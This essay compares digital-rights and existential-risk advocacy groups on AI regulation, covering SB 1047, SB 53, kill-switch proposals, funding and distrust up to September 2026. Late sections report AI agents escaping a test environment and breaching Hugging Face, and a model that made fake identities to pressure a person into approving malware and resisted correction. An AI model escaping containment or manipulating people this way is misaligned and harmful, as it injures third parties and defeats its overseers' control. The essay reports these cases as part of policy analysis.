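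By June, amendments had removed both phrases EFF singled out. Developers now had to report an incident only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill kept its catch-all for harms of comparable severity.

EFF's second objection was to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations later proved mistaken. It agreed that developers should assess the risks of their systems as standard practice, but it thought these penalties were too harsh and doubted that problems would always appear within the bill's 30-day grace period. Developers also cannot control what people do with a finished model. EFF borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who pointed out that a phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link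 or attachment, so a model that refused to write any phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails at all.

The Senate staff answered that no developer had to make the prediction. One that was unsure could adopt the safeguards instead, and staff expected most to do so. A developer that made a mistake in good faith would still be in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. Wiener added that the duties followed practices the leading companies had already adopted.

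EFF somewhat overstated the criminal risk, which came from perjury. Perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so an honest mistake would not have been a crime. EFF's complaint about timing was stronger, since a capability users discovered six months after release would fall outside the grace period. The civil penalties were also large, at up to 10% of a model's development cost (excluding labour) for a first violation, or $10 million for a model that cost $100 million. The phishing example is less convincing for the harms the bill targeted, because if a model gives someone working instructions for a biological weapon, the answer itself is dangerous.

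The June amendments removed the self-certification route, which Assembly staff found confusing because developers had to judge a model that did not yet exist. All developers of covered models would instead have to assess the risks and adopt safeguards. In August, the final amendments dropped the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a more familiar standard in American law.

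### Know-your-customer records

A know-your-customer rule makes a provider identify its customers and keep records on them. Banks have long had such duties, and SB 1047 would have extended them to operators of large computing clusters. An operator would have had to record each customer's identity, business purpose, contact details, means of payment, IP addresses and times of access, keep those records for seven years, and give them to the state on request.

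EFF objected to this on privacy grounds and said it was unclear how the attorney general and other law-enforcement agencies could demand the information. Wiener answered that the rule would help stop malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries from misusing AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee staff noted that the duties applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

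That limit greatly weakens the privacy objection, because very few customers buy computing power on that scale, and most of them are companies. But the limit was incomplete, because the June version also counted some models that developers made by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing covered model. Fine-tuning had no minimum cost, and from 2027 the state could have changed its computing threshold.

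The sponsors conceded less on the know-your-customer rules than on any of EFF's other complaints. The June amendments kept the seven-year period and replaced an annual check on repeat customers with a check before each large use. The rules were still in the bill when the legislature passed it.

### Shutdown powers and the computing cluster

The bill also required computing operators to be able to shut down a customer's model. EFF worried that the state could use this requirement to control models with legal uses, because the bill did not say clearly how officials could demand a shutdown. Encode argued that developers had to be ready to shut a model down if new risks emerged after release. As a protection, the bill required the attorney general to go to court, where a judge could order a shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

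The June amendments limited the developer's shutdown duty to copies under its control, but did less to address concerns about computing operators. The March version required operators to be able to shut models down "in the event of an emergency", but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's summary of the June version does not mention that condition.

The groups disagreed much less about CalCompute. EFF thought a public cluster could promote competition and set high standards for privacy, provided the state funded it fully and it did not depend on the companies it was meant to compete with. The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, similarly feared that private donations would let large AI companies influence the project, and it asked for limits on donors. Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, also wanted to reduce the power of the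 biggest cloud providers.

None of the sponsors seems to have answered EFF's proposal to focus the bill on CalCompute. The CAIS lobbying arm had little reason to accept it, because a public cluster alone would not require frontier developers to do any testing.

### Open-weight models

The dispute over open-weight models was harder to settle by redrafting. In August, Mozilla (2024), the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. They argued that a developer cannot reasonably certify what strangers will do with a general-purpose tool, just as the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They particularly objected to the duty to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about modified copies of a model.

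They also complained that the bill's definition of open source left out models that developers release with some legal or technical restrictions. Another complaint was that state officials could reset the computing threshold from 2027, which might bring startups and academic researchers under the bill as computing became cheaper. However, officials could not lower the bill's $100 million minimum training cost for newly trained models.

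Mozilla supports open models for reasons common in digital-rights campaigns. Outsiders can inspect an open model for bias or security flaws without the developer's permission, and small organisations can build on it without paying a dominant company. After the bill passed the legislature, Mozilla warned that it would make AI "less safe — not more" by concentrating the technology in fewer hands, and asked Newsom to pursue alternatives.

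Part of the safety case for restricting release is that nobody can recall or patch every downloaded copy of a model, and that users can change their copies with little extra training. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). A leaked and possibly unreliable specification put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. A change in behaviour is not necessarily dangerous, but a little retraining may undo safeguards that took months to build.

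The same evidence supports Mozilla's complaint. SB 1047 made the original developer responsible for modified copies until someone had fine-tuned them with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing threshold for a new model. Assembly staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of changes. If models are that easy to modify, either developers should withhold the weights of dangerous models or the law should not hold developers responsible for other people's modifications.

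SB 1047 prohibited releasing a model only when an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It did not ban open release or require a kill switch inside downloaded models. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a model can make mass harm much easier to cause. In 2024, Mozilla described such harms as "as of now theoretical". A supporter of the bill could agree and still want the rule in place early, because a rule adopted after a dangerous release cannot undo it.

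### Age verification

Know-your-customer rules and age verification raise a similar problem, because both require people to identify themselves before using a service. Rules that protect children from chatbots can lead to age checks even without requiring them, since a company that must treat children differently needs a way to tell which users are children. Companies usually examine an identity document, estimate age from a face or infer it from behaviour.

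EFF has campaigned against age-verification mandates for years. It argues that adults have to give up information too, which exposes them to data breaches and makes it harder to read or speak anonymously. CDT raised privacy and constitutional concerns about such proposals in its August 2026 letter to senators. The privacy objection is much stronger for age checks than for the rule in SB 1047, because age checks would affect far more people, while the customers covered by that rule were mostly companies with very large budgets.

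Existential-risk groups have not made age verification central to their work, but their coalitions can still put them at odds with digital-rights groups on the issue. The Future of Life Institute and the CAIS Action Fund signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate, which mentioned further safety requirements for children's chatbots, alongside Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. A digital-rights group might accept all the letter's proposals for frontier models and still worry about how Congress would carry out the part on children.

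### Who may halt a model?

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, 2026, focuses more on requiring developers to be able to stop their models than on letting officials order them to do so. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, companies developing advanced systems would have to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, which could include cutting off users' access.

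The Frontier Act, introduced the same month by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would give officials more power by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that failed to comply could face civil or criminal penalties.

Recent events have strengthened the case for both kinds of law. The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that in July 2026, autonomous agents built on OpenAI models escaped a testing environment during an internal evaluation and breached Hugging Face. A tested shutdown procedure could limit the damage from such an incident if the developer noticed in time and could still reach the computers running the agents.

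EFF also has recent evidence for its side of the argument. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) described how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Trump administration use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans. Export controls then barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company shut both models down entirely to comply. EFF called the sanctions retaliation and noted that other models with similar hacking abilities did not face the same controls.

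According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California has since found one of the supply-chain designations to be unconstitutional retaliation, while an appeals court has upheld a parallel one made under a different law.

A supporter of the AI Kill Switch Act could reply that officials took Anthropic's models offline without such a law, so blocking the Act would not prevent this kind of abuse. That is a reasonable point, but having a shutdown mechanism already in place would make such orders easier to carry out. The risk of abuse depends largely on who can give the order, what evidence they need and whether a judge reviews it. Noble and McSherry wrote that AI policy should respond to real risks, reflect how the technology works and be no more burdensome than necessary to protect the public. A narrow shutdown law with court review might meet that standard,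 though EFF has not said it would support one.

### SB 53 leaves out most of what EFF disliked

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. According to a California Legislature analysis, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on empirical study of how AI systems were developing. He convened a group of experts, and Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency.

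SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The bill also protects certain employees from retaliation for reporting serious dangers.

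The law avoids most of the problems EFF had identified in its predecessor.

- It defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. It has no catch-all for comparable harms.
- Developers do not have to certify that a model is safe, and a statement made in good faith does not count as false if it was reasonable at the time.
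- The law contains no know-your-customer rule.
- It does not require a shutdown mechanism.
- It keeps CalCompute, although only as a plan that depends on later funding.

The co-sponsors of SB 53 put its computing cluster, CalCompute, first when they promoted the bill. Encode's coalition letter of August 2025 (Encode, 2025) and the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) both began their descriptions of the bill with CalCompute.

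The tradeoff for existential-risk groups was weaker rules. SB 53 does not set a standard that a safety framework must meet, so a company can comply with an unambitious framework. Late amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers. Committee staff attributed the cuts to concerns among the bill's opponents, which were business groups. SB 53 therefore shows that the conflict between EFF and the existential-risk groups can shrink without either side persuading the other.

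### Where digital-rights groups stood on SB 53

At least three privacy or digital-rights organisations registered their support: Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance; the Center for Digital Democracy, which works on online privacy and consumer protection; and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which promotes AI rules based on human rights. The September 2025 list of supporters also includes the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory.

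Oakland Privacy is the most informative case, because it joined EFF in taking a "support if amended" position on SB 1047 but fully supported SB 53. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* had singled it out among the bill's supporters at an earlier stage. One small organisation cannot represent a whole movement, but its change of position is what one would expect if SB 53 had dealt with the main objections.

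The registered opponents were all business organisations, with no digital-rights groups among them. EFF, CDT, the ACLU and Mozilla are on neither list. As with the September 2026 letter, their absence proves little. But EFF and Mozilla had written to legislators about SB 1047, so the fact that they didn't register opposition to SB 53 is at least weak evidence that they found it less objectionable. Committee staff also cautioned that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

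### Shared demands

Both groups favour transparency, but they often want different information disclosed to different people. In its 2025 comments on a federal AI plan, EFF asked for openness about the systems agencies buy, so that no secret and untested algorithm decides who keeps a job or gets refuge in the United States. Existential-risk groups mainly want to know what frontier developers find when they test their models. Some of that information can be useful even if only officials see it. SB 53, for example, keeps assessments of models that companies use internally out of the public record. Digital-rights groups have more reason to insist on public disclosure, because they are also trying to hold the government to account.

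Under a June 2026 federal order, agencies would measure the hacking abilities of frontier models against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models crossed the threshold. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objected that the order did not require an unclassified summary for Congress and left outside researchers unable to check the results. An existential-risk group might welcome the testing and still share these objections.

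Groups that agree on transparency in general can also disagree on a specific bill. In a letter to California legislators, EFF (2026) said it supported thoughtful transparency and accountability in AI but opposed A.B. 412, which would have required AI developers to identify and disclose their use of copyrighted works.

Whistleblower protection is easier to agree on, because employees can report many kinds of danger through the same channel. The "Right to Warn" letter, which current and former OpenAI employees published in June 2024, listed entrenched inequality and misinformation alongside human extinction. When EFF wrote about SB 1047, it neither criticised nor endorsed the whistleblower provisions. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and Bullock) recommended protecting people who disclose risks to public safety even when no one has broken a law or company policy. SB 53 does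 this only for catastrophic risks and only for employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. Someone who reported a discriminatory hiring tool would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct.

Existential-risk groups have pressed harder than digital-rights groups for independent audits. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked California to let the state audit developers or to require audits by certified third parties, and the June amendments to SB 1047 would have required outside audits from 2028. Public Knowledge and Demand Progress Action, which are digital-rights groups on a broad definition, signed the September 2026 letter asking Congress for mandatory independent evaluations. EFF has supported risk assessment by developers, which is a weaker demand than outside audits of frontier models.

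California has since returned to the idea. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports that Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one creating a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and the other setting up a state registry and standards for AI auditors.

Digital-rights groups have done most of the advocacy on government use of AI. EFF's requests to Congress on surveillance and Access Now's campaign against AI in the kill chain have no close equivalent in SB 1047 or SB 53, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The two sides overlap mainly on weapons, as the Future of Life Institute has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2015. Existential-risk groups have given far less attention to privacy-invading databases and automated decisions about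 benefits, though limiting these would be consistent with their case against loss of control.

### EFF's position in September 2026

On September 18, 2026, Newsom ordered state officials to study whether California should require a kill switch for the most advanced models and report by November 16. The Korea Times reports that officials also had to consider placing independent auditors inside AI laboratories and requiring companies to report loss-of-control incidents. These ideas are close to what existential-risk groups had been asking for.

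EFF responded the same day. *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (Alajaji, Noble and colleagues, 2026) welcomed the order as a chance for California to lead a needed discussion. It said the most immediate concerns were harms already happening, such as biased algorithms in employment, rather than "sci-fi scenarios" about rogue superintelligence. EFF's *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) lists more people and institutions that use decision-making algorithms, including landlords, courts, insurers and police.

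The 2026 statement is friendlier in tone than EFF's earlier positions. EFF (2023) rejected the idea that AI regulation was needed to avoid catastrophe and told Congress to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. In 2024 it added the distraction claim to its detailed objections to SB 1047. Hayley Tsukayama, who signed the 2024 letter, also wrote the 2026 statement with three others, so the softer response did not come entirely from new people.

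EFF welcomed a study, which is easier than supporting a law, and did not endorse a kill switch. Its priorities have hardly changed since 2023. However, it has accepted public anxiety about AI as a good reason for the state to act, and a study gives it an opportunity to argue for limits on any shutdown power before legislators write one into law.

### Positions by measure

The table records organisations' positions on particular measures. Sponsoring or supporting a bill counts as support for its main provisions, although a supporter may have liked some of them less than others.

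| Measure | Digital-rights groups | Existential-risk groups |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment by frontier developers | EFF called it good practice in 2024 | The CAIS Action Fund and Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, which required it |
| Know-your-customer records for large computing customers | EFF objected on privacy grounds | The CAIS Action Fund and Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, which included the rule |
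| Ability to shut down a model | EFF objected to unclear state powers in 2024; it welcomed California's 2026 study without endorsing a kill switch | Encode argued for it in 2024; the CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored the same bill |
| Government power to stop development or access | EFF opposed the 2026 controls on Anthropic's models | The Future of Life Institute called in 2023 for governments to impose a pause if companies did not agree to one |
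| Safety duties before the release of open-weight models | Mozilla opposed those in SB 1047 | The CAIS Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047; the Future of Life Institute supported it |
| Age verification | EFF opposes mandates; CDT has raised privacy and constitutional concerns | No direct position identified; several groups signed a letter favouring more safety rules for children's chatbots |
| Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection (SB 53) | Oakland Privacy, the Center for Digital Democracy and the Center for AI and Digital Policy supported the bill; EFF, CDT, the ACLU and Mozilla registered no position | Encode and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored it; the Future of Life Institute supported it |
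| Independent audits or evaluations | Public Knowledge and Demand Progress Action asked for evaluations in 2026 | The Future of Life Institute asked for audits in 2024 and evaluations in 2026 |
| Public computing cluster | EFF and Mozilla supported it | The CAIS Action Fund and Encode co-sponsored it; the Future of Life Institute wanted limits on private donors |
| Limits on government use of AI | EFF wants safeguards for constitutional rights; Access Now wants AI out of the military kill chain | The Future of Life Institute campaigns against autonomous weapons |

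## Why has contact been limited?

Digital-rights and existential-risk groups have had limited contact partly because they disagree over particular measures. Those disagreements can't be the only reason, because the groups also share some demands, such as more transparency from AI companies. Six other explanations are common: different beliefs about how capable AI will become, different standards of evidence, different backgrounds and politics, separate funders, suspicion of ties to AI companies, and hostility between prominent people.

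Nobody has tested these explanations directly, but comparing public-interest groups provides a rough check. Public Citizen, Common Cause and Consumer Reports signed the September 2026 letter to the Senate alongside the Future of Life Institute, while EFF, CDT, the ACLU and EPIC did not. If Public Citizen differs from the existential-risk groups in some respect as much as EFF does, that difference can't be enough on its own to prevent cooperation.

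### What each side complains about

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) compiled the fullest collection of grievances in *Views on AI aren't binary*, drawing on academic papers, news stories, blogs and social media. They stress that they are describing stereotypes, not endorsing them. The collection covers researchers and commentators more than advocacy groups.

| Subject | Complaints about AI safety | Complaints about AI ethics |
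|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Its researchers believe the hype about AI and put probabilities on catastrophe without data | Its researchers dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments |
| People and motives | It is a cloistered group of mostly white, affluent men, with an ideology that some critics trace to eugenics | Its critics lump together separate ideas and blame everyone in AI safety for all of them |
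| Resources | It draws money, students and officials' attention away from present harms | It overstates the imbalance, and some of its complaints are really about status |
| Treatment | Its supporters belittle discrimination as a "pet issue" and have gloated over their press coverage | Its supporters use ridicule in place of argument and punish people for raising concerns in good faith |

Critics who object to the ideology use the acronym TESCREAL, which covers transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four other movements. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with the resources available. Longtermists hold, roughly, that people in the far future matter as much as people alive today. Bristow and colleagues reply using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which is general and widely shared, and a conception, which is one detailed interpretation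 of it. A digital-rights group can accept the concept of AI safety while rejecting a conception in which building AGI is central to human history.

Bristow and colleagues also think the two-camp picture is too simple. People disagree about whether intelligence can be quantified, whether open models will become a serious risk, and how much choice anyone has over the technology's direction. Their answers may be correlated, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype. Other communities are also involved, including security professionals, open-source developers and people who want AI development to speed up.

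This is a good argument against guessing a person's views from a label, but the conflict can still be real, because two groups can differ sharply on average even if many people fall between them. Bristow and colleagues accept that some differences are real and treat expectations about out-of-control AI as one of the most basic.

### Beliefs about how capable AI will become

AI safety researchers generally expect that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. AI ethics researchers tend to think the chance of this is negligible for the foreseeable future. According to Bristow and colleagues, this disagreement contributes to many others, including those about how urgent the problem is, how much regulation it justifies, and whether people who warn about rogue AI are sincere.

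EFF has leaned towards scepticism. On July 7, Jue (2026) asked readers of *Help EFF Cut the AI Hype* to support an organisation that was "meticulously cutting through the hype". Two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, but EFF's September statement on California's executive order still contrasted present harms with "sci-fi scenarios" about superintelligence.

Some scepticism about AI's capabilities now looks mistaken. Bristow and colleagues mention critics who dismissed large language models as "spicy autocorrect", but some of these models can break into a company's servers. However, someone can accept that AI is already a capable hacker and still doubt that it will escape human control.

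Different forecasts about AI also give two organisations little reason to avoid each other. EFF objected to SB 1047 mostly because of its vague wording, criminal penalties and provisions on customer records, and someone who expected superintelligence by 2030 could have raised the same objections. Common Cause signed a letter calling AI's risks "plausibly existential", though superintelligence is not the focus of its work. Beliefs about AI's future probably affect an organisation's priorities more than which organisations it can work with.

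### Standards of evidence

People who agree about what AI might do can still disagree about how much proof to require before acting. Estimates of the chance of extinction often cause irritation. According to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the odds that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, and there are no past cases to check either against.

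Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, point out that measuring progress is a problem for existential-risk groups as well as their critics. Environmental campaigners can track their progress by measuring carbon dioxide or water quality. People trying to prevent an event that has never happened have to rely on indirect signs, which they choose partly according to what they already believe. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation central to the AI safety community, closed one of its main programmes because of serious doubts about whether it had done more good than harm.

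Digital-rights groups learned their standards largely in court, where they usually need a client who has suffered an identifiable injury, like the publisher in EFF's first case. Lawyers trained on such cases may be uncomfortable with arguments that start from the probability of harm. This is an inference from the organisations' histories, but it fits EFF's preference for rules about documented uses of AI.

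The incidents of 2026 narrowed this gap by supplying better evidence. Earlier arguments about catastrophe often concerned hypothetical systems, while the recent incidents involved existing models in real computing environments, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that slowing development had not made much sense in 2023, when models could not yet work coherently as agents or carry out significant cyberattacks, but that the situation was now "totally different".

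People still describe the same incidents differently. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejected the word "rogue" as a misleading comparison with human behaviour. Industry critics cited in the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) blamed many of the incidents on poor security at the companies.

Careless security explains well how a model got out of a test, but it explains less well what some models did next. The Associated Press describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, while trying to retrieve data from a simulated network, created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malware. Anthropic found it very difficult to shift the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real developers.

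People who disagree about the cause can still agree on a remedy. Someone who blames careless companies and someone who fears uncontrollable agents both have reason to want outsiders to inspect the companies' test environments.

### Backgrounds and politics

AI ethics and AI safety grew out of different disciplines. Bristow and colleagues trace AI ethics to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science. They associate it with egalitarian values, which prioritize people who already carry the heaviest burdens. They associate AI safety with utilitarian values, which aim to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations.

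Campos and Schiff trace AI safety to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2000, and to transhumanists, who welcomed the prospect of a "post-human" future. A community of self-described rationalists later formed around the blog LessWrong, and effective altruism became increasingly influential from the early 2010s. Critics have called the resulting field a near-monoculture.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey of 17 AI safety experts, conducted about two years earlier, in which the main complaints about their own community were that it was too theoretical and too insular. Transformer also describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office where most of the crowd were men and nearly all were white. Politics also limits contact between the two groups. A former Biden official told Politico that the left in Washington thinks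 effective altruists are "the devil".

These differences in background would make a first meeting awkward, but they probably explain why the two groups developed separately better than why they remain apart. EFF, like the AI safety community, has its roots in computing, so it has more in common with that community than Common Cause does. Yet Common Cause signed the September letter, as did the conservative Institute for Family Studies. In February 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at the institute's offices.

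### Who funds each group

The largest funder of existential-risk work is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Campos and Schiff report that it had made $330 million in grants in this area by 2023. Longterm Wiki's pages *FAR.AI* and *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* list two large grants from 2025, copied from the funder's grant records. FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, later signed the September letter.

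Digital-rights work has more varied funding. EFF raises money directly from the public, with memberships starting at $10 a month. A newer source for some other groups is Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative that Omidyar Network (2025) announced in October 2025 and co-chairs with the MacArthur Foundation. MacArthur's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* lists ten foundations in the coalition, including Ford, Kapor and Mozilla.

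| Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated use or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | FAR.AI | $28.7 million | Three years, for technical research, fellowships, a governance team and related costs |
| Coefficient Giving | Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5 million | Two years of general support |
| Humanity AI | CDT | $500,000 | First round of grants, 2026 |
| Humanity AI | AI Now Institute | $500,000 | First round of grants, 2026 |
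| Humanity AI | Distributed AI Research Institute | $500,000 | First round of grants, 2026 |
| Humanity AI | A project led by the research group Data & Society | $3 million | A programme called AI Civics |

The figures for Humanity AI come from secondary reports, which disagree on how many organisations received grants of $500,000. Causeartist's *Humanity AI awards $18M to shape AI for the public good* (2026) counts nine, while Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* counts twelve. Both put the first round at about $18 million.

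The record for Coefficient Giving is incomplete too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* relies on the grants Coefficient Giving has published and says the total of the funder's unpublished AI safety grants is unknown. The bulletin also reports that Longview, another funder in the field, directed more than $60 million in 2025.

FAR.AI's grant was 57 times the size of CDT's, but the two grants are a poor guide to the overall balance of funding, because both organisations can have other income and FAR.AI's money was largely for research. The balance may also be changing. If Humanity AI spends its full $500 million, it will average $100 million a year, compared with roughly $40 million to $50 million a year for Open Philanthropy's AI programme between 2016 and 2023. But Humanity AI has to spread its money much more widely. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations commit $500 million to curb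 AI developers' influence* lists Humanity AI's five priorities as democracy, education, artists, work and personal security.

Separate funding gives organisations little reason to start joint projects. Coefficient Giving made both of its grants under a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and none of Humanity AI's five priorities is about extinction. An organisation that wanted to spend a year working on both surveillance and loss of control might not fit neatly into either programme. But funding is a poor explanation for why an organisation didn't sign a letter, because signing costs almost nothing.

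### Grants and influence

Grant records show who received money, how much, and the funder's stated purpose. They do not establish that the money changed a grantee's opinions or that officials followed the grantee's advice. Bristow and colleagues report a complaint that goes much further than these records do, namely that AI safety supporters used their resources and organisation to get sympathetic people into influential positions and to shape how governments responded to AI.

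Members of the existential-risk community disagree about the effect of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Campos and Schiff report that some think it helped OpenAI succeed and so made AI development faster and more dangerous. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety. That people with a close interest in the grant cannot agree on whether it mattered suggests that the size of a grant is an unreliable measure of power.

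Despite their funding, the existential-risk groups have also lost important fights, including the one over SB 1047. They face well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer.

### Suspicion of ties to AI companies

The ties between existential-risk groups and AI companies are well documented. Campos and Schiff describe how Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who was then the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's lead donor and became DeepMind's first investor. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million and helped found OpenAI. Amodei led OpenAI's safety team before leaving to start Anthropic. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, said in the survey of safety experts that if people worried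 about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

Companies can also profit from talk of extinction. Bristow and colleagues note that such talk makes a company's products sound powerful, which helps the company attract investors and staff. It may also encourage rules that large companies can afford to follow but small competitors cannot. Some AI ethics researchers would like people who warn of extinction to acknowledge these benefits whether or not the danger is real. That seems reasonable, since a true warning can still benefit companies.

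But a group can give the same warning as an AI company without sharing the company's interests. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which several AI companies are trying to build. The organisers of the March 2026 protest took their demands to Anthropic's office. Campos and Schiff found the existential-risk community divided over whether OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm.

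Public Citizen's behaviour is strong evidence that distrust of companies need not prevent cooperation. In August 2026, dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked governments to help defend against AI-driven cyberattacks. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that Public Citizen's JB Branch accused them of fighting regulation for years and then crying for help, and demanded binding rules and independent oversight. The next month, Public Citizen signed the letter to the Senate with the Future of Life Institute and the CAIS Action Fund. It evidently distinguished the companies from the groups trying to regulate them.

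### Hostility between prominent people

Bristow and colleagues found the subject so sensitive that they withheld some references to protect individuals and did not name the people they thanked for comments. In the harsh examples they did publish, critics describe concern about extinction as a fetish and a pseudo-religion, and some AI safety supporters treat work on discrimination as trivial. Such hostility can limit contact even among people who took no part in it, because they may lose friends or professional standing if they are seen with the other side.

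The two groups clash less in formal research, where Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found confrontation rarer than attempts to bridge the divide. Researchers are probably more polite in papers than on social media, but Bristow and colleagues also think that news and social media exaggerate the conflict.

Most of the best-known insults came from individual researchers and writers, and it is unclear how much they affected advocacy groups. EFF's dismissive remark about "sci-fi scenarios" was about an idea and named no organisation. Personal hostility therefore explains the bitterness of the 2023 debate better than it explains the decisions of policy staff in 2026.

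### September 2026 as a test of distrust

In the summer of 2026, AI companies began to report incidents that existential-risk groups had long predicted. On July 16, Hugging Face announced an unusually automated cyberattack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI had been testing the models' ability to exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped and attacked a real company. The immediate damage was limited, but observers called the incident the first real-world case of loss of control.

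More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies then asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace AI development. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that the signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign but agreed that a slowdown might be necessary. According to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*, he added that a slowdown must not feel like regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their own advantage.

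On September 9, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Three days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Altman and Musk backed him the same day, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. Berkowitz wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest laboratories "rarely agree on anything".

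The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. He did not propose to stop training models. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) adds that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown.

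AI companies were now warning about the same danger as their critics on the existential-risk side, which was awkward for digital-rights groups that distrusted the companies. On September 14, Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group known for its campaigns against surveillance and the military use of AI, responded with *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). In it, the group's director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but that people should believe them about the danger.

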